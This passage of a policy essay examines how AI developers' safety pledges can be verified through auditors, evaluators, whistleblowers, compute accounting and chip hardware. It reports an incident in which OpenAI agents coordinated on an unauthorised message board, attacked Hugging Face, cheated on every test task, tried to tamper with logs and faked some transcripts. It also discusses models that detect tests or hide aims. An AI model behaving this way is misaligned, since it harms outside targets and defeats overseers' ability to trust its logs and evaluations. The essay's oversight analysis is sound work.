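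The assumption that a lone pause makes nobody safer is also questionable. Williams and Freund think that a pause by Anthropic would have been a credible sign of serious danger and might have prompted others to act together. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives some support to the idea that rivals follow a good example. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies then take more interest in it. This is an executive's account of his own company, and a rival gives up much less by copying a popular practice than by copying a pause.

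A developer may also be able to accept a short delay even if it could not accept a long one, as Anthropic's six-week delay suggests. Outsiders should be especially careful when several developers claim at once that stopping would hand the lead to someone less responsible, since they cannot all be the most responsible. Anthropic acknowledged in July 2026 that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

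### Clauses that depend on competitors

A developer can build this argument into its promise by making the promise depend on what its rivals do. Anthropic's policy had an exception of this kind from the start, as Williams and Freund recount. In 2023 it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help to prevent. The exception was much broader in the second version of the policy, from October 2024, which let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. If Anthropic did so, it would also have to press the US government to regulate the risk.

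In 2026 Anthropic replaced the exception with commitments for three situations. Two concern "highly capable" models, which could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost or dramatically accelerate AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It can stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

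The remaining commitment can apply earlier. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a "significant effort" to match it, but will not necessarily delay a model to do so. Williams and Freund welcome this promise because it could encourage companies to compete on safety.

The new version also changes what happens when nobody knows what competitors are doing. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and needed a reason to lower them, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and needs evidence before it must raise them. Anthropic admits that it will often lack enough information to tell whether one of the situations applies. Its promise to delay also leaves out what may be the most likely case, a close race in which one competitor is careful and another is not. The company says it would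 strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it does not commit to doing so.

If every developer adopts such clauses, they may all wait for one another. If A promises strong safeguards once B has them, and B promises the same about A, both can keep their promises forever without improving anything. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, but they conclude that being honest about a promise's limits is better than keeping a promise the company would not follow in practice. I think they are right about honesty, but a conditional promise deserves credit only for the situations in which it would bind.

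A drafter can reduce the waiting problem by requiring some safeguards unconditionally and naming the competitors that count. The clause should also specify what evidence about those competitors is enough and who decides. Otherwise, a developer can always justify waiting by pointing to one careless rival.

### Promises that bind once enough others sign

Developers can also avoid waiting for one another by signing a common agreement that takes effect only when enough of them have joined. In the payoff table, A could sign an agreement to pause that binds only if B signs too. A still gets 0 if B refuses, and gets 4 if B signs and both comply. Signing is therefore never worse than refusing, as long as both developers comply.

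When several developers are involved, the drafter has to choose how many must sign before the agreement takes effect. Suppose there are five and the agreement requires four signatures. Each may hope the other four will sign, so that it can carry on alone and take their customers. If all five must sign, no developer can gain this way, but any one of them can block the agreement. A reasonable rule would require signatures from every developer whose absence would make the others want to leave, and let smaller ones join later. The agreement would also need an exit clause in case a newcomer caught up.

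Such an agreement removes the fear of pausing alone, but developers are still tempted to cheat afterwards, because one that secretly continues gets 6 instead of 4. The signatories therefore need inspection and penalties that meet the same condition on F and p as a single developer's promise.

Agreements between developers may also break competition law. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of many agreements against their harm to competition, but they treat some, such as a bare agreement between competitors to limit output, as illegal whatever the motive. A court might put an agreement to slow AI development in that category. The law firm contrasts this with an agreement to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable,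 which a court would view very differently. Existing statutory exemptions offer only partial protection.

Developers had worried for some time that cooperating on safety might break the law. Anthropic had already asked regulators for guidance on which kinds of safety cooperation are legal, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). In September 2026, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down. They based the claim largely on public statements that the companies' leaders had made on a single day. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, according to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). That distinction helps a developer with a policy it can adopt and change alone, like Anthropic's, more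 than it helps one that signs a text binding several rivals.

US officials have mostly said that companies need no antitrust exemption to cooperate on safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, invited developers to bring him their concerns and referred to a 2014 statement that lets companies share technical information about cyberattacks. But warning a rival about a dangerous flaw carries much less legal risk than agreeing when to release a model. Companies can ask the department to review a specific plan in advance. A favourable answer would reduce the risk of a government case, although private plaintiffs could still sue. An agreement on pace is therefore safest if the government requires it by law.

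### The 2026 proposals for joint pacing

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier developers published an open letter called Pacing the Frontier. It had 1,324 signatures when Willison described it, including those of Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development, meaning AI research done by AI systems, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reads this as a request to prepare for later coordination. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague. According to Axios, Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the letter, so it was not simply a protest by staff against their managers.

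On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that developers must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and that a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face during a test that July. He thought an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure.

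Amodei proposed that every frontier developer admit outside evaluators, that developers in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes Amodei as preferring regulation for the limits because it would also cover unwilling companies. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that, since laws take time, he wanted companies to work on voluntary standards in the meantime.

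The essay of 30 November was closer to a draft law. Amodei proposed compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, limits on AI that builds its own successors, and rules on the general pace of development. He had already called for government power to block dangerous releases in an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He still opposed a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might overtake democracies.

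The new proposal included a waiting period before a new model could help build the next one. Anthropic already waits 14 days before using models that advance the frontier this way, with an exception for safety work, and Amodei wants a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, according to Freedom Bunker. In the payoff table, such a law would impose the disadvantage of waiting on both developers and punish either one if it continued, but it would not solve the problem of competitors abroad.

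Critics see these proposals as an attempt at regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to protect themselves from competition. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, and he thought they wanted barriers against challengers. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei asked for a slowdown.

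These objections are strongest against a private agreement on pace, which could preserve the leaders' positions without any outsider checking whether it made AI safer. They are also fair objections to rules with high fixed costs, because a small company would find the same audit harder to afford. Amodei's earlier proposal partly addresses this by requiring tests only for models above a compute threshold.

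The waiting period is harder to explain as an attempt to protect the leading developer. If it applied only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's internal rule does, it would slow the leader and give others time to catch up. But a waiting period for every large model would also delay challengers, which would preserve the leader's advantage. Lawmakers should therefore look closely at which models the rule covers, whatever they think of Amodei's motives.

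They would also have to make breaches detectable. A developer could use a new model too early on its own computers, where neither customers nor competitors would see it. If safety work remained exempt, an inspector would have to tell whether the model was being used to study its successor's dangers or to help build that successor.

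## Checking compliance with auditors, evaluators and staff

A penalty deters a developer only if somebody is likely to discover the breach. Most breaches would happen inside the company, so the people best placed to discover them are auditors who compare its conduct with a stated standard, evaluators who test its models, and its employees.

### Matching the evidence to the promise

A drafter should first ask what traces a breach would leave. A developer that secretly diverts chips has to falsify its computing logs, while one that ignores a danger threshold may leave no trace except a missing test.

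| Kind of promise | Evidence most likely to reveal a breach | What that evidence can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional, such as pausing at a trigger | Tests of the model, and records of when the company ran them | A capability that the tests failed to bring out |
| Resource, such as reserving a tenth of compute | Job logs, compared with bills for chips and with what researchers say | Product work labelled as safety research |
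| Structural, such as consulting an independent body | Minutes, and interviews with that body's members | Pressure on members that nobody wrote down |
| Standing, such as never doing a certain kind of work | Observation inside the company, and reports by staff | A lapse known to only a few people |

Records are easy to check, but the company writes them, and they cover only what happened. When OpenAI's executives refused their safety team's requests for chips, no computing job ran, so a log of jobs would have shown nothing odd. An auditor could have learned of the refusals by interviewing the researchers. For the example pledge, the auditor should count the hours safety researchers used and also ask them whether they were able to book chips 30 days ahead. The auditor should choose whom to interview and meet them without a manager present.

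### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. As NDTV Profit (2026) describes it, each company agreed to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats.
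2. An internal team makes sure that those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The design is sensible in outline, because the people who run the controls do not make the final judgment on whether they work. Suppose the internal team, the auditor and the committee each miss 30% of failures. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss only 2.7% of failures. But if they rely on the same logs, a false log can cause all three to miss the same failure, and they could miss as many as 30%. An outside auditor therefore adds most by collecting evidence that the internal team did not supply.

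The accord leaves open most of the terms that would make this likely. NDTV Profit reports that the accord sets no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, so they may write the rules for their own audits. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. Auditors can judge this only if the designers wrote down their intentions beforehand.

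A developer that had made the example pledge could break it and still satisfy the accord. It could hire an auditor of its choice, show the auditor the quarterly totals but not the logs, and ask only whether staff had followed the company's reporting procedure. The auditor would report to the board committee. All four layers would be in place even if the developer had given half of the reserved chips to its product teams.

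The signatories disagree with the White House about how much the accord achieves. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start", as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Amodei's description fits the text better. The accord states that it may make sense to turn its steps into law, and Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools. Lawmakers would find it easier to regulate audits that companies already have than to introduce new ones.

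### Who picks and pays the auditor

A company that chooses its own auditor can replace it the next year, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI developers, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

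Working without a fee reduces an evaluator's dependence on the developer but does not end it. METR took no payment when it investigated a cyberattack by OpenAI's agents in August 2026, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. But the work used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models, according to Stan's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). A small nonprofit could hardly afford that much computing for every investigation it was asked to do. The model METR used also came from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack.

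On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two acts that made California the first US state to regulate who may audit AI companies. One of them, SB 813, sets up a voluntary scheme under which the state designates expert auditors as independent verification organisations. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) allows the company under assessment to pay its auditor at reasonable market rates, but no payment may depend on the result. Before designating an auditor, the state must also consider whether the auditor depends on the company for its operations or management. The state must write procedures for suspending auditors that take account of conflicts of interest, misleading reports and lapses in cybersecurity.

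The other act, AB 1405, covers anyone who audits compliance with California's AI laws. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that from 2029 these auditors must register with the state. They may not assess their own earlier work, or assign anyone to an audit who held major responsibility at the company for the matter under audit within the past year. They must keep their reports for at least ten years. A June version of the bill, summarised by CalMatters, also banned auditors from negotiating for a job with a company while auditing it.

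These rules deal well with bribes and obvious conflicts of interest. They do less about soft pressure, because the company still decides whom to hire and whether to rehire them. More importantly, SB 813 does not require any developer to have an audit. An earlier version would have created a state commission and required the state to write minimum standards. Legislators removed both provisions on 24 August. BSA, a trade association of software companies, welcomed the change but still called the scheme premature.

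The law does give companies one reason to volunteer for an audit. If somebody sues over harm caused by an AI model, the fact that the company had an audit to a standard identified under the act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Developers therefore have a motive to hire a credible auditor, since a court might ignore a poor one, but also to prefer a credible auditor who finds little.

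SB 813 has further gaps that matter to anyone drafting a commitment. It covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so an audit of a purely voluntary pledge would probably fall outside it. A developer might avoid this by writing the pledge into the safety framework that California already requires it to publish. The act also gives auditors no right to enter a company or see its records, and their annual reports to the state cover their methods and funding, not their findings about each developer.

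The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Governor Newsom signed on 18 September, requires officials to publish the criteria for designated auditors by May 2027 instead of January 2028. The order also commissioned advice on stronger measures. The state released that advice in November, but it isn't binding until the legislature acts. The advisers recommended independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). CalMatters reports that they also suggested licensing auditors and considering whether officials, not companies, should assign them. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that auditors would get sufficient access to models and would give regulators unredacted findings.

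Having the state assign auditors would be the most valuable of these changes, because a developer could no longer punish a strict auditor by dropping it. The developer could still pay for the audit. Officials might assign someone who knows too little, since few people outside the developers have the necessary skills. The European Union has made some progress towards building its own pool of experts, and Stan reports that it appointed 60 independent experts in June.

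### How much an outsider can see

An auditor's independence helps little if the auditor sees only what the company chooses to show. Anthropic's policy provides for several kinds of outside scrutiny, which differ mainly in how much the company controls what the reviewer sees. A yearly review of procedural compliance checks whether the company followed the steps in its own policy. This suits structural promises, since a reviewer can confirm, for example, that the board consulted the Long Term Benefit Trust before it changed the policy. But a company can follow every step and still reach the wrong conclusion about a model.

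Outside review of Anthropic's risk reports is a more substantive check, because the reviewers assess the company's reasoning about danger. But the policy requires it only in limited circumstances. The reviewers also start from a document that the company wrote, so they can find weak arguments more easily than omitted facts.

Evaluators who work inside the company can look for those facts. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to admit them, and California's order asked officials to study whether every large frontier developer should have designated auditors on its premises. A long stay helps because a company can stage a good impression more easily for a day than for a year. However, evaluators who share an office with the people they assess may come to see problems the way those people do. They may also soften a report to avoid losing access. A fixed term and a right to publish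 would reduce both risks.

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack is the best public example of what access can reveal. OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face while taking a test of their hacking skills. California has since sued OpenAI over the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days.

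They found about 1,200 agents using an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 joined the attack, according to noze. Within four hours, the agents had found a way to cheat on every task in the test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept the cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs, according to a summary by the Redwood investigator Greenblatt (2026). Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the scoring worked. An evaluator who could only send questions to OpenAI's public products could not have discovered any of this.

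The investigation also showed that a company's logs can be false even if no manager has lied. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were faked. An auditor of AI systems should therefore compare logs with a record that the systems could not alter.

OpenAI still controlled much of what METR could learn. It defined the incident period as 7 to 13 July, and METR focused mostly on those days. OpenAI could also ask for redactions. METR stated that, except where its report noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. That is reassuring about those conclusions, but not about other periods. OpenAI deserves credit for agreeing to the visit, but another developer could refuse, whereas government investigators of air accidents do not need the airline's permission.

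| Arrangement | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | What the auditor can see | Who gets the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Left open | Left open | Left open | A committee of the board |
| California's SB 813 | The company | Usually the company, at market rates | Whatever the parties agree | Whatever the parties agree |
| California's November proposals | Possibly the state | The company | Enough of the model to test it | State regulators, unredacted |
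| METR at OpenAI | METR and OpenAI, by agreement | No fee, but free credits from OpenAI | Six days on the premises | The public, with redactions |

Under the example pledge, the developer gives its totals to "an outside auditor", which leaves most of the same gaps. A drafter could close them by having a government agency or a university choose the auditor for all five years and having the developer pay the full fee into a separate account at the start. The auditor would need access to the original logs and to staff, and would have to publish its conclusion every quarter. The developer could ask the auditor to withhold trade secrets, but not the conclusion.

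### How many records to check

A developer may run an enormous number of computing jobs in a quarter, so the auditor has to check a random sample. Let f be the share of records that are false and s the chance that a check recognises a false record as false. Each check then exposes one with probability fs, and the chance that n checks expose at least one is

1 − (1 − fs)ⁿ.

Suppose 2% of the records are false. If the auditor recognises every false record it checks, 150 checks have a 95% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰) of catching at least one. If it recognises only half of them, the chance falls to 78% (1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰), and the auditor would need about 300 checks to get back to 95%.

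The quality of each check therefore matters as much as the number of checks. If an auditor only confirms that a job is labelled "safety research", s is close to zero and no sample is large enough. A better auditor would read the code, ask the researcher what the job was for and look at the results.

Repeating the audit helps if the misses are random. An auditor with a 78% chance of catching false records each quarter has a 95% chance of catching them at least once over two quarters. But if the auditor can never recognise one kind of false record, such as product training disguised as a test of safety methods, a developer that learns this will use only that kind, and further checks will find nothing.

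Sampling records at random can also miss large diversions, because jobs differ greatly in size. Suppose the developer logs 100,000 jobs in a quarter as safety research, and they add up to the promised 100 million chip-hours. If 20 of them are actually product training runs of 2.5 million chip-hours each, the developer has diverted half of the chip-hours, yet only 0.02% of the records are false. A random sample of 150 records would have only a 3% chance of including any of those runs. The auditor should instead pick chip-hours at random and examine the job that each belongs to. Each pick then has a 50% chance of landing on a product run, and five picks have a 97% chance of finding at least one.

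The auditor also needs a rule for what to do after finding a false record, because honest employees sometimes mislabel jobs. If 0.5% of an honest developer's records are wrong by accident, a sample of 150 will contain at least one error 53% of the time. Declaring a breach each time would soon discredit the audit. A sensible rule is to correct the record, take a larger second sample of similar jobs, and report a breach only if the errors are numerous or mostly favour the developer.

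An auditor cannot find chips that are missing from the log by sampling its entries, however good the sample. The example pledge promises a percentage, so a developer could appear to comply by leaving some of its product computing out of the total. To catch this, the auditor has to start from invoices for chips and electricity, or from technical measurement of the computing itself, and check that each item appears in the log.

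### What tests of behaviour cannot establish

Auditing models is harder than auditing chips. A developer might promise never to release a model with hidden aims of its own. That promise concerns the model's inner properties, but most tests observe only how it behaves on the tasks it is given. A model with a hidden aim could behave exactly like one without it if none of the tasks gave it a reason to act on that aim.

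Running more tests reduces uncertainty only about situations like those tested. If a model passes 3,000 randomly chosen tests without a failure, the evaluator can be 95% confident that it fails less than 0.1% of the time in such situations. A model that handles a million similar requests a day could still fail almost 1,000 times daily. The result is also weak evidence about unusual situations, such as one in which the model could gain control of the computers it runs on. And since some recent models behave differently when they detect a test, a model with a hidden aim might pass only because it detected the test.

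Such tests can still be useful. The more likely a bad model would have been to fail, the more a pass should reassure people. Suppose an evaluator initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim, and suppose that a model without one always passes.

| Chance that a model with a hidden aim would fail the tests | Remaining suspicion after a pass |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
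| 90% | 1.1% |

Evaluators can raise the figure in the left-hand column by making tests hard to tell from real work, or by studying what models did when no evaluator was talking to them, as METR did. But nobody knows the figure precisely, and a developer that wants to release its model will be inclined to assume it is high. A failure is much easier to interpret than a pass, because no number of passes can prove that a model never deceives its users, but one clear case of deception disproves it.

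Behavioural tests can therefore expose some breaches of a promise about a model's inner properties, but cannot show that the developer has kept it. Drafters do better to commit the developer to actions that an auditor can confirm: running certain tests before release, letting outsiders design some of them, publishing the failures, and withdrawing a model if specified behaviour appears later. A developer can do all of this and still release a dangerous model, so drafters should not present these promises as a guarantee of safety.

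### Staff as a source

Employees often know about a problem long before an auditor could. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day companies signed the White House accord that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. Anyone who had heard those warnings would have had a reason to inspect the company before the hacking began.

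A single report from an employee can also make an audit far more efficient. In the example with 20 disguised training runs, a random sample of 150 records would almost certainly miss them all. An engineer who had worked on one could tell the auditor which records to check. The report alone would not prove a breach, since employees can be mistaken or resentful.

California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, protects whistleblowers who disclose significant health and safety risks from frontier models, according to the Governor of California's (2025) summary, and the Attorney General can seek civil penalties from companies that break the law. The California Legislature also exempted employees' reports from the state's public records act, so journalists and employers cannot use it to obtain them. The November proposals would extend protection to contractors and former employees. AB 1405, at least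 in its June version, also protects whistleblowers at auditing firms.

These protections may not cover people who report every kind of broken promise. A researcher who reveals that a developer reserved 5% of its compute for safety instead of 10% has exposed a breach of the example pledge, but might struggle to show that the shortfall is a significant risk to health and safety. The developer should therefore also promise, in the pledge itself, not to punish anyone who gives the auditor information about compliance.

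The details of such a clause matter. Suppose a developer dismisses a safety researcher who has been talking to an outside evaluator. The developer says the researcher broke its rules on sensitive information, but the researcher believes the dismissal was because of what the evaluator learned.

Outsiders could not settle this dispute without seeing what the researcher shared and which rules applied to it. Both accounts might be partly true. A developer has real secrets to protect, including security flaws that an attacker could use, and a researcher could break a rule about them while telling an evaluator something important. But whoever was right, other employees would have reason to fear that they could be fired for talking to an outside evaluator. If they became more cautious, evaluators would learn less from them, even at a company that had formally granted access.

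A drafter can reduce that fear by settling the rules before any dispute arises. The developer and the auditor should agree on a short written list of subjects that staff may not discuss with the auditor, and staff should be free to discuss anything else. If the developer wants to dismiss someone who spoke to the auditor within the past year, the independent board committee should review the evidence first, and the auditor should hear the employee's side.

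## Checking compliance by measuring computing power and model training

Most research on verifying AI promises starts with compute, because a company cannot train a frontier model without thousands of specialised chips, even if it discourages its staff from talking and keeps false logs. Inspectors can count chips, whereas anyone can copy data or a training method without leaving a trace. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, so inspectors who start at the factories have few places to watch. A large training run also occupies many chips for weeks or months.

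To estimate the compute in a run, multiply the number of chips by the operations each can perform per second, the share of that capacity in use and the length of the run in seconds. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, at 40% of capacity for 30 days:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 10²⁵ operations.

California's SB 53 treats a model as a frontier model if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations. A run of that size would need about 96,000 such chips for the same 30 days, or 10,000 chips for about nine and a half months.

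### From the factory to the finished model

Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* describes how an inspector could use these facts to enforce a limit on large training runs. In this scheme, chips occasionally save a record of the model they are training, and their owner keeps enough information to show how that model was produced. Inspectors check the records from a sample of chips against the owner's information. Someone also tracks chip sales so that nobody can build up a large stock outside the system. Later researchers have developed this scheme into a chain of four checks.

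Checking compliance starts with knowing where the chips are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a simple method that governments could use immediately, in which inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. A more advanced method would have each chip answer signals from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. The owner would reveal only the chip's rough location and would not have to let anyone into the building. However, the chip must sign its replies with a secret key, and current chips may not protect that key well enough.

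Inspectors then have to find out what the chips were used for. In compute accounting, a data centre keeps a register of its computing jobs, lets inspectors verify the entries, and shows that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. Suppose a site has 100,000 of the chips described above, which gives it 216 million chip-hours over 90 days. If a developer uses 40% of each chip's capacity, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million chip-hours, so inspectors who verify 68% of the site's total can rule out such a run there in that period. But if the developer could use 60%, the run would take only 46 million chip-hours, and inspectors would have to verify 79%. They therefore need a good estimate of the highest efficiency anyone could achieve, and how to produce one is still a research problem.

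The register might describe a training run that never took place, so inspectors also need to confirm that the declared run produced the declared model, which they can do by repeating parts of the run. The developer saves a copy of the model at regular intervals, together with the data used in between. An inspector picks some intervals at random, repeats the training from the copy saved at the start of each, and checks whether the result matches the next saved copy, allowing for the small differences that arise even when the developer has reported the run accurately. If the developer misreported 30% of the intervals, ten random picks would have a 97% chance of including at least one of them.

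Repeating ten intervals out of 1,000 takes only 1% of the original compute, but for a run of 10²⁶ operations that still requires about 960 chips for 30 days. The inspector would also handle the developer's code, data and model, which are its most valuable secrets. Both sides would therefore have to trust the data centre that repeated the intervals, something Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

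The last check is for undeclared sites. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for secret buildings, partly because developers can increasingly spread one training run across many smaller data centres. In some cases inspectors might have to monitor sites with as few as 5,000 chips. Tracking also has to cover chips sold before it began, so owners would have to declare those chips and let inspectors count them.

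### Six layers of evidence

No single instrument performs all four checks reliably. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of verification, based on published research and 18 expert interviews. It considers only activities that use thousands of chips for several months, which would exclude small companies and most university research.

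| Layer | What it can show | Trade secrets at risk | Readiness in 2025 | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Which code, data and model a chip worked on | Few, if a secure system reads the chip's records and reports only a verdict | Basic versions common, adequate ones still to be developed | Requires trust in the chip's supplier, and owners may have to replace insecure chips |
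| Taps on the network between chips | Whether the traffic matches the declared job | Many, unless the analysis stays inside a secured cluster | Under research, though some versions could fit existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
| Sensors such as power meters, combined with partial re-running | Whether declared jobs are genuine and add up to the site's total | Few from the meters, many from re-running | Under research, though sensors could fit existing sites | Nobody can yet convert physical readings into operations precisely enough |
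| Whistleblower programmes | Any breach that an employee knows about | Few, if reports are narrow and confidential | Ready | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between people's accounts | Depends on the questions | Ready | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and undeclared work | Many, and without the owner's consent | In use | Other countries can hardly check the findings |

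Baker and colleagues argue that each of the six layers, once complete, could verify compliance alone, so a government that had all six could tolerate a weakness in one. Most of the technology does not exist yet, and they expect that a determined state could bypass the layers inside and around the chips until research has made substantial progress. The layers that rely on people are available sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state that punishes disloyalty.

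Scher and Thiergart are also cautious about the technology, finding that most of the mechanisms they surveyed need years of development. They are more hopeful about what governments could do without it, because inspectors with physical access can often do the job of an unfinished device. They think countries could probably verify many agreements, even at short notice, if they were willing to open their data centres to inspectors, so the main obstacle in the near term would be political.

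Both works assume that the party under inspection is a powerful state trying to cheat. A government checking a company on its own territory has an easier task, since it can demand electricity bills, enter buildings and punish a refusal. Baker and colleagues point out that even the parties to a treaty can agree to treat a refusal to cooperate as a breach in itself. Any promise that depends on inspection should include such a clause.

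Under the example pledge, counting chips would reveal any that the developer had left out of its log. If it left out a tenth of its chips, it would appear to have 900 million chip-hours a quarter instead of 1 billion. It could then reserve 90 million for safety research and report a share of 10% when the true share was 9%. But nobody can tell from a power meter whether a job was safety research. Anthropic's 6% estimate for safety work, which Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) dates to the week of 13 to 20 July, depends on how the company classified its own work.

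Baker and colleagues warn that inspection could also leak sensitive information, slow innovation and concentrate power in whoever runs it. The risk is greatest for devices that can shut down chips as well as monitor them, so they suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

### Hardware that holds its owner to a promise

Devices of that kind could also let a developer bind itself in advance. Scher and Thiergart describe a Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee (FlexHEG), in which a secure processor sits beside each AI chip. The processor can save copies of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared job, or control which other chips the chip communicates with. A protective enclosure destroys the chip if it detects tampering. Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips.

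To make a commitment, the owner would load a rule and an end date into the processor, which would block changes to the rule until that date. For the example pledge, the developer could set a tenth of its chips to accept only jobs that an independent trustee had approved. Each processor would hold a secret key and use it to sign a statement of the rule and its end date. Anyone with the matching public key could confirm that the statement came from that processor, without seeing the jobs.

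This addresses time inconsistency more directly than a fine does, because it makes breaking the promise impossible until the term ends. But an owner who plans to abandon the rule can wait until then.

Renewing early solves part of that problem. Suppose the owner sets a term of 24 months and every three months extends it to 24 months again. If the owner misses a renewal, everyone can see it, and the chips remain bound for another 21 months. In general, a term of L months renewed every k months gives at least L − k months' warning. Competitors and regulators could use that time to ask for an explanation or prepare their own response. Renewing only on the last day of each term would give them no warning.

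A longer term gives more warning but locks in a badly written rule for longer. The owner could reduce this risk by allowing early changes that both it and an outside party approve, although the commitment would then be only as firm as the outside party. The hardware binds only the chips that carry it, so a developer could follow its rule on those chips and train a forbidden model on others. The signed statements are therefore worth little without a count of all the developer's chips. Until independent experts have tried hard to break the devices, a signed statement deserves less confidence than the mathematics behind the signature alone would justify.

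### Whether compute still tracks danger

All of these methods measure compute well, but compute is only a proxy for what they are meant to limit. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that proving a developer stayed below a set number of operations does not prove that its model is safe. Regulators chose compute because models trained with more of it were usually more capable, but that relationship has weakened.

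*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* raised this problem in February 2025. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, before reinforcement learning teaches it to carry out tasks. The paper cited reports that leading companies were struggling to improve models by making pretraining larger, and it warned that rules based on the size of pretraining runs would become less effective. It was too pessimistic about pretraining, which has since improved quickly, but its warning about the rules has proved more accurate because developers now get more capability from each computing operation.

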